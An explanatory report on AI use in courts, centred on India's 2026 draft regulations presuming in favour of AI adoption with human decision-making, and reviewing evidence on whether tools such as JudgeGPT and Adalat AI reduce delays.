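# AI in judicial decision-making: the presumption in favour of adoption, human primacy and written reasons for restriction

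## What do courts use AI for, and why does the default matter?

Artificial intelligence (AI) in courts means software that learns from data to produce text, predictions or recommendations for a case or for running the court. The uses range from checking that a form is complete to, in a few places, issuing a ruling. By mid-2025 a European register listed 160 such tools in courts and tribunals worldwide, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Current and emerging uses of AI in courts and tribunals*, part of an Australian inquiry. Courts adopt these tools mostly to cut delay and improve access to justice, and nearly all of them insist that a human judge still decide. The draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence in Courts (the Draft Regulations), which the Supreme Court of India (2026) published for comment in June, would keep the decision with the judge and presume that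 courts should otherwise adopt AI responsibly.

### Delay in the courts

In July 2026 India's law minister told Parliament that 56.4 million cases were pending in the country's courts, as Pandey reported in *Over 96,000 Cases Pending In Supreme Court* (2026). Most pending cases are in the subordinate courts. The National Judicial Data Grid, the official public dashboard of court records, listed more than 49.9 million there, 6.47 million in the High Courts and 92,755 in the Supreme Court, according to Kashmir Life's *Jammu Kashmir High Court Pendency Rises to 44,551 Cases* (2026). In the district and subordinate courts, 81,275 cases are more than thirty years old, according to Bar and Bench's *26 cases pending in Supreme Court for 30+ years* (2026).

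The backlog is growing. Grid figures for 28 July 2025, given in a parliamentary answer from the Ministry of Law and Justice (2025), add up to 53.1 million cases, about 3.3 million (6%) more than a year earlier. By mid-November 2026 the total had passed 58 million, according to *7,300 district judiciary posts vacant, 5.8 crore cases pending across India* (Mohanty, 2026). The Press Information Bureau's *The Digital Transformation of the Indian Judiciary* (2026), a government document, reports that courts dispose of more cases each year than people file, but Data For India's *Judicial pendency in India* shows more filings than disposals every year. The rising total fits Data For India's account better, unless courts have also been entering old cases in the grid late.

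The grid also records reasons for delay, including absent parties, missing documents and stays (orders that halt a case). Retired judges who spoke to Mohanty instead blamed the years it takes to fill a vacant judge's post. Software can help with missing documents but cannot fill vacant posts.

In England and Wales, by contrast, a count of pending cases leaves out much of the problem. Sargeant (2026), in *Artificial intelligence & justice*, a review of the UK evidence, describes significant delays from court and tribunal backlogs, but also legal aid and advice services that are short of capacity and many people whose legal problems never reach an adviser or a court. Backlog figures don't include those people, so a tool that helped them bring their claims could both widen access to justice and lengthen the queue.

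### Language models and risk scores

One of the two kinds of software that come up often in the debate is the language model, a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to predict which words come next. It can summarise a file or draft an order in fluent prose, but prediction alone does not check whether the prose is true. The resulting errors are called hallucinations. They are plausible but wrong, such as a precedent that no court ever decided or a summary that misstates what a witness said.

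Sargeant treats hallucination as a structural feature of language models. Connecting a model to a database of real legal sources reduces errors but doesn't eliminate them, so a court has to ask how much error it can accept in a given task and how likely the user is to catch it. By May 2026, a tracker had recorded 64 UK cases of poor use of language models, some involving invented authorities. People without lawyers accounted for 37 of the cases.

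A risk-scoring tool assigns a person a number or category for how likely they are to do something, such as reoffend or miss a hearing. It relies on records of people who have already been through the justice system, so it reproduces any skew in those records. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Benefits and risks of AI*, an earlier paper from the same inquiry, explains how this happens. First Nations people make up 1.2% of Victoria's population but 12.6% of its prisoners. A tool that isn't given a person's race can still infer it from schooling or address, and if its high scores keep more people from one group in prison for longer, the next round of training data will be even more skewed. Courts encounter such tools mainly in bail, sentencing and parole, and the Draft Regulations ban them altogether.

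### One civil case, from filing to judgment

Take an invented case. A shopkeeper in Chennai pays a wholesaler for stock that never arrives, and sues to get the money back.

A court's registry first checks a litigant's papers for defects, such as a missing signature or an unpaid fee, and returns any that are defective. The Supreme Court of India and the engineering institute IIT Madras have built a prototype tool that automatically flags defects in the Court's filings and extracts the details of the case. Two hundred lawyers have access to it, according to the Press Information Bureau.

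Software can then help assign the case to a judge and set a date. Mistakes at this stage are easy to overlook because nobody has yet said anything about the law. Poland assigns judges with an automated system whose source code the authorities have not published. According to the Victorian Law Reform Commission, the system once gave 56 cases to a single judge and few or none to others, and it has faced legal challenge.

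Suppose the shopkeeper's documents are in Tamil and the wholesaler's in English. A court could use AI to translate them. Translation is the most visible use of AI in Indian courts. By March 2025, the Supreme Court's judgments portal held over 83,000 translations into 18 Indian languages, more than two-fifths of them in Hindi. Quality varies with the language. InTouch, an Australian family violence service, found its AI translator more accurate in common languages and uneven in less common ones such as Urdu.

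Speech recognition can transcribe hearings, as it already does for some of the Indian Supreme Court's constitutional cases. It can also invent words, and Sargeant notes that it may handle some accents and technical vocabulary less reliably than mainstream speech. In a trial of a transcription tool at the Magistrates' Court of Victoria, three of about eight judicial officers (38%) rated its accuracy unsatisfactory. That sample is too small to tell us much about transcription in general. The court also found that a human still had to identify the speakers.

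Judges use AI to research the law and work through case files. Indian courts are piloting LegRAA, which helps with legal research and document analysis. Some judges have used public tools. In 2023 a judge of the Punjab and Haryana High Court used ChatGPT to research cruelty and bail while deciding a bail application. Other tools summarise and sort documents, such as OLGA, which the Higher Regional Court in Stuttgart uses on thousands of diesel emissions claims, where a single complaint often runs past 100 pages. In September 2025 a tax tribunal judge became the first judge in England and Wales to confirm in a reported decision that they had used Microsoft's Copilot. The judge used it to summarise the parties' documents and made every evaluative judgment personally.

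Another use is to help with drafting. Lord Justice Birss, the lead judge for AI in England and Wales, has used Copilot to look for internal inconsistencies in his draft judgments. Spain went further in 2022, introducing legislation to support algorithms that could write all or part of a draft decision.

Software can also predict who will win. The shopkeeper's lawyer might want a forecast before filing, and the Dutch prosecution service uses a tool that indicates possible outcomes in court. Predictions about a named judge are more contentious. The Victorian Law Reform Commission's *AI in courts and tribunals* records that France banned them in 2019, with a penalty of up to five years in prison. France's Constitutional Council reasoned that profiling could put pressure on judges and encourage litigants to behave strategically.

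Courts rarely use AI to make the decision itself. The exceptions include China's "smart court" system, which automates judgments in some cases, and local courts in Argentina, which use an AI tool to issue rulings in tax foreclosures. The Victorian Law Reform Commission found no evidence of judges in Victoria using AI to form the reasons for a decision, and the people it consulted thought that the risk grows as a tool comes closer to judicial decision-making.

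### Administrative and adjudicatory work

Rules on court AI usually start by separating running the court from judging the case. The Supreme Court of India's draft defines an adjudicatory function as work that directly involves applying law to facts to determine a party's rights, liabilities, status or obligations. Hearing a suit, recording evidence, framing the issues and giving judgment are all adjudicatory. Every other function is administrative, including filing, fee computation, notices and preparing the daily list of hearings. The distinction matters because, under the draft, a certified tool used only for administration can be exempt from the requirement to verify its output each time.

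Most of the steps in the shopkeeper's case fall clearly on one side or the other. Two do not.

A summary of evidence can affect a judgment, even though it looks like clerical help, because it leaves some of the evidence out. The draft permits "document summarisation" alongside legal research, without separating a summary of a precedent from a summary of testimony. If the wholesaler's driver mentions in passing that the lorry left the depot empty, and the software omits the remark, a judge who reads only the summary will decide the case without knowing it, even though the software has not applied any law to the facts. The Supreme Court of Victoria tried to address this in guidelines of May 2026, which allow court-approved tools to produce summaries and chronologies but say that these do not replace reading or listening to the evidence, according to Digital Watch's *Practice Note on AI issued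 by Australia’s Supreme Court of Victoria*. SUPACE, a tool of India's Supreme Court, is a harder example because its purpose includes understanding the "factual matrix" of cases, according to an official answer to the Parliament of India, and understanding the facts is a large part of a trial judge's work.

Ranking cases for hearing raises a different problem. The draft treats scheduling as administrative and permits AI for "docket prioritisation", which is reasonable when the software sorts by filing date. But where cases can wait for decades, the order of hearing may determine what a judgment is worth. If the wholesaler goes bankrupt in the sixth year, a ruling for the shopkeeper in the tenth may bring her nothing. Any ranking by urgency or strength also requires some view of the merits. Brazil's VICTOR project, for example, filters appeals to the country's Supreme Court partly by whether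 they meet the constitutional threshold for a hearing, which is a legal test. Whether a ranking is clerical seems to depend less on which office runs it than on whether it uses clerical criteria, such as date and case type, or assesses prospects of success.

### Presumptions, burdens and three possible defaults

A legal presumption is a conclusion that a decision-maker must accept until someone shows the contrary. For instance, many legal systems presume that a person is dead if nobody who would naturally have heard from them has done so for seven years. The heirs then don't have to prove the death, and anyone who says the person is alive has to bring evidence, a duty lawyers call a burden.

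A presumption in favour of adopting AI has this same structure, but it applies to a choice rather than a fact. A missing person is either alive or dead, whereas whether a court should use a summarising tool depends partly on how one weighs speed against the risk of error. The duty that goes with this presumption is therefore better called a burden of justification. Someone must give reasons or evidence, and if they fail to, the default stands.

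A court system has three options. It can allow AI unless someone justifies a restriction, as India's draft does. It can keep AI out until someone justifies its use. Or it can set no default and assess each tool individually.

Suppose that a High Court is considering a tool to summarise witness statements. If good trials show that it saves weeks and leaves out nothing important, all three systems should adopt it. If the trials show that it regularly omits crucial testimony, all three should refuse it. The systems differ when the trials show neither, for example because clerks report that the tool saves them time but nobody has measured what it omits. The first system then adopts the tool, and the second rejects it. The third, which weighs each case separately, has no rule for this situation, so the committee in charge will probably rely on instinct or on what the court already does, which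 may act as an unstated default. Existing practice can favour either outcome. A tool that needs a new budget does not get bought, while one that is already on judges' computers, as Copilot Chat has been in England and Wales since April 2025, tends to stay in use.

Evidence is usually this thin at present. Sargeant mapped 45 AI tools in or next to the UK justice system, 27 of them live, and found public evaluations for only a small minority. Those evaluations relied on staff's own reports of time saved and satisfaction. No study in the review examined outcomes for people whose cases went through an AI-assisted process in a UK justice setting. Some agencies may hold unpublished tests, but litigants and outside critics cannot use those to argue for or against a tool. Several of India's main court tools, including LegRAA and the defect checker, are still in pilot testing. With so little evidence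 available to overturn a default, the choice of default comes close to deciding whether courts will use many of the tools now on offer.

This raises three questions. Should the law presume in favour of using AI in courts when so little is known about how it affects the parties? If courts use it, what keeps the decision human, especially when software has chosen what the judge reads or which case the judge hears first? And what must a court's written reasons contain when it restricts or refuses a tool?

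## How does the presumption in India's draft regulations work?

The Supreme Court's Artificial Intelligence Committee, headed by Justice P.S. Narasimha, published the Draft Regulations as a "preliminary draft" on 3 June 2026. It asked for comments by 20 June, then extended the deadline to 15 July after stakeholders requested more time. The Court was already using AI without a general framework to govern it, according to Supreme Court Observer's *Order in the Digital Court* (2026). Earlier in the year, a trial court had also relied on a fabricated precedent, and in July the Supreme Court identified six in one order of the National Company Law Tribunal.

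LiveLaw's *SCAORA Submits Recommendations On Supreme Court's Draft AI Regulations, Raises Concerns* (2026) reported on 18 July that an association of lawyers who practise before the Court had urged caution. News coverage since then mentions neither a revised text nor a notification bringing the rules into force. On 24 November, a Hindi news report by Jagran (2026) on how AI is changing India's courts still described them as draft rules.

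Under Regulation 1(2), the Chief Justice of India must notify the date on which any final regulations would take effect in the Supreme Court, and the chief justice of each High Court must do the same for that court and the courts and tribunals below it. Different provisions can start on different dates, so a High Court could adopt the prohibitions immediately and adopt the presumption later or never.

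### Can the Supreme Court bind the other courts?

*Comments and Suggestions on the Draft Regulations for Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Mishra, Narain and colleagues, 2026), a submission from a study group at Jawaharlal Nehru University, points out that the draft cites no constitutional or statutory authority. Article 145 of the Constitution lets the Supreme Court regulate its own practice and procedure, with the President's approval and subject to any law Parliament makes. Articles 225, 227 and 235 give the High Courts authority over their own procedure and over the courts below them. Tribunals get theirs from the statutes that created them. Yet Regulation 24 would let a new Apex Body at the Supreme Court set "minimum mandatory standards" for every court in the country. Dave (2026) raised the same doubt in *Whether Draft AI Rules Apply To High Courts?*, eleven days after the draft was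 published.

Regulation 1(2) partly answers the objection, since a High Court whose chief justice notifies the rules has in some sense chosen them. But it isn't clear that notifying the rules is the same as making them under the High Court's own powers, or that it amounts to consent to standards the Apex Body sets later. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the Supreme Court make rules for itself and offer them to other courts as a model, citing its model rules on live-streaming as a precedent. Under either approach, the presumption would probably apply only where a High Court had adopted it.

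### Regulation 16(1), phrase by phrase

Every court "shall actively seek opportunities" to deploy AI of a certain kind. The Supreme Court of India defines "Court" to include tribunals and statutory commissions, so the duty applies to them as well as to rural magistrates and the Supreme Court. Courts must look for these opportunities but do not have to buy a tool. A district court cannot approve one, because that power belongs to the High Court's AI Committee, and the draft sets no penalty for a court that never looks. The main pressure comes from Regulation 45, which requires each High Court to publish an annual report on the AI it uses, so a High Court that had done nothing would have to disclose that.

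The tools a court looks for must "demonstrably" improve access to justice, reduce delays or enhance administrative efficiency. Any one of these benefits is enough, so a tool that saves clerks an hour a day but does nothing for litigants still qualifies. "Demonstrably" implies that someone has already shown the benefit, but no provision sets out what counts as showing it. According to Mishra and colleagues, nobody has published an assessment of whether existing tools in India's courts, such as SUPACE or the translation software SUVAS, achieved their aims, or of their error rates.

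The word "demonstrably" qualifies the tools a court must look for, but it does not appear in the presumption that follows, which favours "responsible adoption of AI in Court processes" in general. The wording therefore allows a narrow reading, in which the presumption covers only tools whose benefits someone has demonstrated, and a wide one, in which it covers any AI in court. A summarising tool that clerks like, but that nobody has tested for omissions, would probably benefit from the presumption only on the wide reading. The narrow reading seems to fit better, because the two halves of the rule form a single sentence and Regulation 17 repeats "demonstrably". It would also make India's default milder than it first looks.

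"Unless proved otherwise" is the hardest phrase to apply. An objector can prove that a tool misquotes witnesses, but whether to adopt the tool is a choice, which can't be proved in the same way. Presumably the objector must show either that the tool doesn't deliver its benefit or that its harm outweighs the benefit. The draft doesn't specify who must prove this or to what standard. Regulation 16(2) seems to require less than proof, since it calls for reasonable written reasons for a restriction, and a concern can be reasonable without being proved.

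The draft does not define "responsible" either. The obvious way to fill the gap is with the other principles in Chapter II, which include fairness, privacy, explainability and human primacy. On that reading, the presumption would not apply to a tool that discriminates by caste, because adopting it would not be responsible. An objector who revealed the discrimination would therefore have no presumption to overcome. But someone would have to show that a tool complies with the principles before the presumption could apply, and that burden would naturally fall on whoever proposes the tool. If the definition of "responsible" were demanding, the proposer would have to prove so much that the presumption would have very little effect.

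Finally, a proviso excludes two uses from the presumption. AI may not "replace humans as far as decision-making is concerned", and courts may not use it to predict the outcome of disputes. The first ban is wider than the draft's separate ban on machine-made judgments, because it isn't limited to decisions by judges. A registry program that rejects a defective filing before anyone has looked at it also makes a decision. The ban on prediction probably doesn't apply to lawyers, because the draft ties the term "Court process" to the functions of a court. The Chennai shopkeeper's lawyer is not obviously taking part in such a process when running a forecast in the office before filing.

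### "Innovation over Restraint"

Regulation 17 also encourages adoption, and its title, "Innovation over Restraint", comes from the financial sector. A committee of the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, listed the phrase third among seven principles, or sutras, for AI in finance. The committee reported on 13 August 2025, according to Chambers and Partners' *MeitY Unveils India's Approach Towards Regulating Artificial Intelligence*. The electronics and IT ministry then adapted the sutras for every sector in its India AI Governance Guidelines, released on 5 November 2025. The phrase appeared in the draft rules for courts seven months later.

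Regulation 17 takes much of its wording from the third sutra, as set out in the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026). The sutra calls for governance that is a "catalyst for impactful innovation" and, "all other things being equal", places responsible innovation ahead of "cautionary restraint". The regulation repeats the first two phrases exactly and encourages courts to prefer "active and responsible adoption over restraint".

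The drafters changed the justification from economic development, global competitiveness and resilience in the sutra to judicial efficiency and easy access to justice in Regulation 17. They also gave the idea more legal force. The ministry had deliberately avoided prescriptive regulation, as AZB & Partners' *MeitY Releases India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025) noted, but Regulation 17 is a rule that uses "shall". The Wire had already argued that the sutra in effect creates a presumption in favour of deployment, which Regulation 16 makes explicit.

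Regulations 16 and 17 look like a stronger and a weaker version of the same preference, although Jaiswal (2026), in *Critical Analysis Of India's Draft Regulations For Use Of Artificial Intelligence*, sees a contradiction between them. Regulation 17 is a tie-breaker. If an AI Committee finds that transcription software and a stenographer are equally accurate, fast and cheap, it should prefer the software. Such ties are probably rare. More often the committee won't know whether other things are equal, because nobody has measured the harm. Regulation 17 does not help the committee then, but Regulation 16 does, at least on the wide reading.

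### What approval leaves for the presumption to do

Courts would need permission every time they wanted to use AI, though someone who read only Regulations 16 and 17 might expect them to be free to use it until somebody objects.

Under Regulation 18, the Appropriate Authority decides which areas of court work may use AI. That authority is the Apex Body at the Supreme Court and the AI Committee, a committee of judges, at a High Court. Regulation 19(1) lists eleven permitted uses, among them case management, transcription, translation, legal research, chatbots for litigants and the anonymisation of judgments. Each still requires prior written approval and supervision by a nominated officer. Uses not on the list also need approval, and an impact assessment must precede any of these approvals. Regulation 11 limits the tool to its approved purpose, so a court with clearance to translate judgments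 with a tool would need separate clearance to translate testimony with it.

The AI Secretariat, the committee's permanent office, can give some tools expedited approval under Regulations 34(4) and 46(7), which largely duplicate each other. The tool must do only administrative work, involve no personal data of the parties, not affect adjudication and be "functionally similar" to one the Appropriate Authority has already approved. Regulation 46(7) adds a thirty-day limit.

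Few tools are likely to qualify. Most registry work involves parties' names and addresses, so handling personal data would usually be enough to disqualify a defect checker or a listing tool. A dashboard of case totals might qualify. Mishra and colleagues also object to the similarity test because it assumes that tools stay the same after approval. Supreme Court Observer raises a related problem with all approvals under the draft. Suppliers often update commercial models, sometimes without public notice, so the software in use may soon differ from the version a court tested.

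The presumption guides the people who grant permission. Under Regulation 16, a registry still needs permission to start using a tool, but the AI Committee should favour approval when the evidence is inconclusive, and must record its reasons in writing if it refuses. Similarly, a town can require a permit for every new house while telling its planners to grant one unless they find a good reason not to.

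It does much less about delay. The AI Committee must meet at least every three months, but the draft sets no deadline for an ordinary approval and does not treat an unanswered application as granted. A committee that does not act on an application has arguably not refused it, and so owes no reasons. If the two regulations are meant to overcome bureaucratic inertia, as Jaiswal thinks, they do little about one of its most common forms.

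Mishra and colleagues argue that the presumption reverses the burden of justification and leaves affected people to demonstrate harm, but this is only partly right for the approval stage. The committee cannot approve a tool without an impact assessment covering its purpose, data and risks, so those who want the tool will usually have to produce evidence first. However, litigants have no right to be heard before the committee decides. The committee may invite suggestions from universities, researchers and companies, but Regulation 33 does not mention litigants or their lawyers. In practice, the committee would have to find the case against a tool itself and then decide whether it was good enough. Litigants would normally enter the process only after the tool was in use, and would then have to show that it had harmed them.

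### Risk and the absolute prohibitions

The presumption weakens as the stakes rise. Regulation 12 requires AI use to be proportionate to the nature, complexity and risk of the task. Where a tool poses a higher risk to liberty, legal rights or the integrity of judicial outcomes, the court must add safeguards, including independent oversight and a human-in-the-loop (a person who must review the output and keeps the final decision). Regulation 7(3) subjects systems that nobody can explain to heightened scrutiny and requires courts to restrict them in "high-risk applications" affecting liberty or rights, so the default there is restraint. Mishra and colleagues note that the draft leaves "high-risk" undefined. Since nearly every lawsuit affects somebody's legal rights, a strict committee could apply these provisions to most work that touches the merits.

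For some uses the presumption disappears altogether. Regulation 20 provides that nobody may, in any court process:

- use personal data to train, test or refine an AI system without the Appropriate Authority's prior approval;
- reach a judgment, order or finding through an algorithm alone or solely on AI-generated material;
- let AI adjudicate or sentence without a human-in-the-loop;
- use risk scoring for any purpose, including flight risk, reoffending, bail eligibility and the credibility of parties or witnesses;
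- use an undisclosed, opaque or unexplainable system that may materially affect a party's rights or liberty;
- predict, profile or infer the future conduct of parties, accused people, witnesses or lawyers;
- monitor judges, lawyers, litigants or others in and around the court, unless a law specifically authorises it;
- submit AI output as an independent source of evidence without disclosing that AI produced it;
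- use AI in a way that may compromise the confidentiality of judges' deliberations or the independence of their decisions.

The draft calls these prohibitions "absolute and non-derogable", so no authority can relax them, but several have conditions. For instance, a court may train a system on personal data with prior approval, and may monitor people where a statute allows it. The bans on risk scoring and on predicting people's conduct have no such exceptions.

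The ban on opaque systems could also prohibit uses that Regulation 19 permits, such as legal research and document summarisation, because nobody can fully trace how a large language model arrives at a particular sentence. Language models may still count as explainable, since the definition depends on whether a system can generate a comprehensible account of how it reached an output. A language model will readily produce such an account, and the draft contains no test of whether it is accurate.

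### Is the ban on outcome prediction secure?

Mishra and colleagues argue that the draft regulations do not expressly protect the ban on predicting the outcome of disputes from being relaxed, even though the drafters evidently meant it to be absolute. Regulation 56 allows a chief justice, for written reasons, to relax any provision for a particular court, AI system or set of circumstances, except the prohibitions in Regulation 20. The ban on outcome prediction is in the proviso to Regulation 16, not in Regulation 20.

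But Regulation 56 also bars any relaxation that violates the general principles in Chapter II, which includes Regulation 16. The Data Security Council of India's *Brief on Draft Regulations for Use of AI in Courts, 2026* (2026) also treats those principles as a limit on the power of relaxation. This answers most of the objection, though a chief justice might still argue that the general principle in Regulation 16 is the presumption itself, and that the proviso is a detail attached to it.

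A better reason to move the ban into Regulation 20 is that the draft's own remedies apply only to violations of that regulation. Regulation 21 requires that these violations go to the AI Committee, which can suspend the system. Under Regulation 52, a party can apply to the court for an order only if harmed by a use that Regulation 20 prohibits. Someone harmed by outcome prediction alone would have to rely on whatever remedy the general law provides.

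The Chapter II limit also protects the presumption. A chief justice could not exempt family courts from Regulation 16, for example, because it is a general principle and Regulation 56 does not allow general principles to be set aside. By contrast, the impact assessment, one of the main checks on the presumption, is in Chapter V, so a chief justice could waive it for a particular tool as long as the waiver violated none of the principles.

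### A transcription tool and a bail tool

Suppose the registry of a High Court wants software to transcribe witness testimony. Kerala's High Court already requires one such tool, Adalat AI, for recording witness statements, according to Jagran.

An application to use a transcription tool for testimony goes to the AI Committee with a full impact assessment. It does not qualify for the thirty-day route, even if the court has already approved a similar product, for at least two reasons. Testimony is full of personal data, and the draft treats recording evidence as adjudicatory work, although transcription looks clerical.

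Suppose the registry's trial shows that the software is fast and accurate in English, but nobody has tested it on witnesses who speak Tamil. For English testimony, the benefit is demonstrable and the presumption favours approval. For Tamil, the committee should approve the tool on the wide reading of Regulation 16 unless someone proves that it performs badly, but on the narrow reading the presumption does not yet apply. Regulation 6 also forbids courts to deploy a system that introduces bias on grounds of language, which is a good reason to test first. The committee could approve the software for English and wait for test results before approving it for Tamil. Even then, a designated officer would have to review each transcript and certify its accuracy.

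Regulation 20 bans a tool that predicts bail outcomes if it estimates whether an accused person will abscond or reoffend. If the registry proposes such a tool, the committee cannot approve it, however well it performs in trials, and nobody has to prove that it does harm.

A tool that predicts judges' decisions is harder to classify. Suppose it uses past orders to estimate how likely a judge is to grant each bail application, and the registry wants to list the most promising ones first so that fewer people wait in jail for bail they will probably get. The ban on predicting conduct covers parties, accused people, witnesses and lawyers, but not judges. The draft defines risk scoring as estimating an individual's future behaviour. A lawyer could argue that this includes a judge's behaviour, or point to the words "bail eligibility", but neither argument is certain to succeed. The registry could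 point out that Regulation 19 permits "docket prioritisation".

The proviso to Regulation 16 is the clearest bar to this tool, because forecasting a bail order means predicting how a dispute will end. If the registry used the tool anyway, an accused man whose application went to the bottom of the list might spend extra weeks in jail. He could not count on the special remedy in Regulation 52, because he would first have to persuade the court that Regulation 20 also covered the tool.

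## Does AI shorten delays and widen access to justice?

The draft asks that court tools "demonstrably" reduce delay or improve access to justice, but few have evidence that they do. One large trial in Pakistan suggests that judges close more cases when they have a chatbot and training in how to use it. The speed figures for Adalat AI, the transcription tool now in thousands of Indian courtrooms, come from its makers and users. In the United States, many more people have sued without a lawyer since chatbots became common, but complaints that look AI-written don't seem to win more often.

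### A trial with Pakistani judges

Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) describe the trial in *Courts of Tomorrow*. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for Pakistan's trial judges that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models. When a judge asks a question, the software searches about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes, adds the ten most relevant passages to the question, and produces an answer with footnotes that the judge can open and check.

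About half of the country's trial judges (1,559) signed up. The researchers randomly assigned 1,197 of them to receive the chatbot and six 90-minute lectures on using it. Another 180 got the chatbot and a general course on law and technology, and 182 got only the general course. In the first 40 weeks, judges trained to use the chatbot logged in nearly 60 times on average, compared with about 20 times for those who got the chatbot and the general course.

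Pakistan publishes court output by district, not by judge, so Mehmood and colleagues compared districts. The number of cases resolved rose more in 2024 in districts where a larger share of judges had received the chatbot and its training that March. In the median district, where about one judge in five had the tool, the estimated gain was 1,848 cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's output. Appeals per thousand resolved cases did not rise, though it will take years to see how many of those appeals succeed.

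The economist David Autor called the 6.3% figure credible, if not overwhelming, in *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* (2026). Arithmetic is one reason to be more cautious.

If one judge in five accounted for a 6.3% rise across a district, those judges must have closed almost a third more cases on average. Yet they sent the chatbot about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the trial decided about 27 cases. That is about one prompt for every five cases, which seems too few to produce a gain that large.

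Some of the rise may have other causes. Another 492 judges received the chatbot in September and October 2024, within the year being measured, but the estimate treats them as not having it. A district's share of equipped judges also depended on how many had volunteered. According to the trial's analysis plan, *Courts of Tomorrow* (2024), 979 judges signed up in the first wave and the researchers drew 487 of them at random. Judges chose whether to sign up, and districts with many keen judges may have been improving anyway. However, Mehmood and colleagues found that before 2024 the districts looked similar and had not been diverging. The tool and training probably raised output, but the size of the increase is uncertain, and there is only one year of data after the rollout. The researchers' estimate that each dollar spent on JudgeGPT saves about $38 depends on the size of that increase.

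The trial also measured how many cases were closed, not how long each case took. Chandra, Chen and Nagarathinam did measure time in a smaller randomised trial in India, which tested chatbots on an online platform for Lok Adalats, community forums that settle disputes. Users engaged more, but their disputes took about as long to resolve.

### Transcription in Indian courtrooms

Adalat AI, a non-profit, operates in more than 4,000 courtrooms across nine states, according to J-PAL's project description *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial State Capacity*. Kerala has gone furthest. Dhanam's *Kerala to make AI transcription mandatory in all courts from November 1* reported that the state's High Court began a pilot in a few Ernakulam courts on 1 February 2025. Nine months later, the High Court made the software the main way of recording witness testimony in the district courts.

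Its co-founder, Utkarsh Saxena, told the Stanford Social Innovation Review that work that used to take five to ten minutes now takes seconds. ThePrint's *4000 Indian courts have done away with typing* reports that a judge in Patna went from disposing of four cases a day to eight. Neither figure comes with a comparison group.

The Patna judge had no stenographer and had been writing testimony by hand, so a doubling is possible for him. A judge with a good typist has less to gain. According to ThePrint, fewer than 10% of Indian courtrooms have a skilled stenographer, which suggests that many judges are closer to his position, but also that a result from one court may not hold in another.

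Any estimate of the time AI transcription saves has to subtract the time spent checking transcripts. Kerala's policy requires judicial officers to verify every transcript "meticulously", according to BOOM's *Can AI Comprehend the Complexities of Indian Courtrooms*. Adalat AI's chief legal officer told ThePrint that the company's software was 95% accurate even when sceptical judges spoke fast to confuse it. If he meant 95% of words, a 2,000-word deposition would contain about 100 errors. In early trials in Kerala, the Malayalam transcripts were full of mistakes, and the company later released an improved version.

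Better evidence may come from a pilot in Odisha, where researchers randomly assigned 80 courtrooms to use Adalat AI or carry on as before, and from a randomised evaluation they plan to run across a whole state. They intend to measure disposals, adjournments, and the number and quality of judgments. J-PAL's description gives no results yet.

Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to adoption. Adalat AI gives courts its software for free, and donors cover its running costs, which it reported as 20 to 30 million rupees a year (about $240,000 to $360,000). If the software does help, even a modest gain would be worth that cost.

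### Research, translation and sorting

India's court tools include SUPACE, which picks out facts, suggests precedents and drafts outlines for judges, and SUVAS, which translates judgments, according to Global Voices' *When the Judge Meets the Algorithm* (2025). The Press Information Bureau credits the country's court tools with improving efficiency, but this is the government's own assessment of a programme it funds.

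Mishra and colleagues also complain about the lack of published evaluations of Saransh, another court tool. They asked for an independent evaluation as a condition of keeping the tools in use. Regulation 41 of the draft provides for a review of existing systems, but the review covers only whether they comply with the rules. Mishra and colleagues also asked the drafters to quantify the link between AI and a smaller backlog, if that is the aim. The Lok Adalat and Adalat AI trials do not supply the missing evaluations, because they test different tools.

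Other countries adopted court AI with similarly little evidence. *Pakistani Judges Give Their Verdict on JudgeGPT* describes the Pakistani trial as the first major independent assessment of AI that judges were using, although Brazil and India were already rolling out tools. The researchers had built the chatbot themselves, so the assessment was not fully independent.

Brazil's VICTOR and Stuttgart's OLGA both sort large volumes of similar material, which software can plausibly do much faster than clerks. But sorting is a small part of handling a case, and a claim sorted in seconds can still wait a year for a judge.

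In Shenzhen, China, a judge reaches an initial decision, a language model drafts the reasons and the judge revises them. Sargeant summarises a field study by Liu and Li in which judges found this useful mainly for moderately complex cases. They already had templates for simple cases, and the model could not handle the hardest ones. A court whose backlog consists mostly of simple cases might therefore gain little from such a tool.

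In England and Wales, the government announced in February 2026 that it would expand the use of AI to transcribe speech, summarise judgments and schedule cases. UK evaluations rely on staff estimates, which can omit the time spent correcting a summary even when staff answer honestly. These estimates also do not measure whether cases ended sooner.

### Why saved time may not shorten the queue

A case passes through several stages, and the slowest one limits how many cases a court can finish. If a registry checks filings twice as fast but the judge hears the same number of cases a day, cases wait for a hearing instead of waiting in the registry.

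Even at the slowest stage, the time saved depends on how much of the work the software replaces. If a judge spends a fifth of each day waiting for a typist and automated transcription halves that wait, it frees a tenth of the day, enough for about 11% more hearings. Lawyers and witnesses still have to attend the extra hearings, and absent parties are one of the recorded reasons for delay in India.

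New cases matter as well. Take an invented court that receives 100 cases a month and closes 95.

| Situation | New cases a month | Cases closed a month | Monthly change in backlog |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Before AI | 100 | 95 | +5 |
| AI raises disposals by 10% | 100 | 104.5 | −4.5 |
| Cheaper drafting also raises filings by 10% | 110 | 104.5 | +5.5 |
| Each case also takes 10% more of the court's time | 110 | 95 | +15 |

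With a 10% rise in disposals, the court can handle 4.5% more filings before its backlog starts growing again. With the 6.3% rise estimated in Pakistan, it would close about 101 cases a month and could handle only 1% more filings.

A shrinking backlog can also take decades to clear. If the court starts with 3,000 pending cases and reduces that number by 4.5 a month, it needs more than 55 years.

The number of pending cases is an imperfect measure of delay, however. If the court takes cases in order, someone who joins a queue of 3,000 waits about 32 months when the court closes 95 cases a month and 29 months when it closes 104.5. The wait is still 29 months at first if filings rise to 110 a month. The backlog then grows slightly faster than it did before AI, but the court decides more disputes and each new litigant waits less than they would have without the software. The last row of the table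 shows the bad outcome, because the court does more work on each case without closing more of them.

### Has AI increased filings?

People without lawyers now file far more civil cases in US federal courts than they used to. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) compared about 2.8 million filings from before and after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Self-represented plaintiffs brought an average of 6,423 cases a quarter after the release, up 55% from 4,152 before it. Cases brought by lawyers fell by 3%, so total filings rose by only about 3%.

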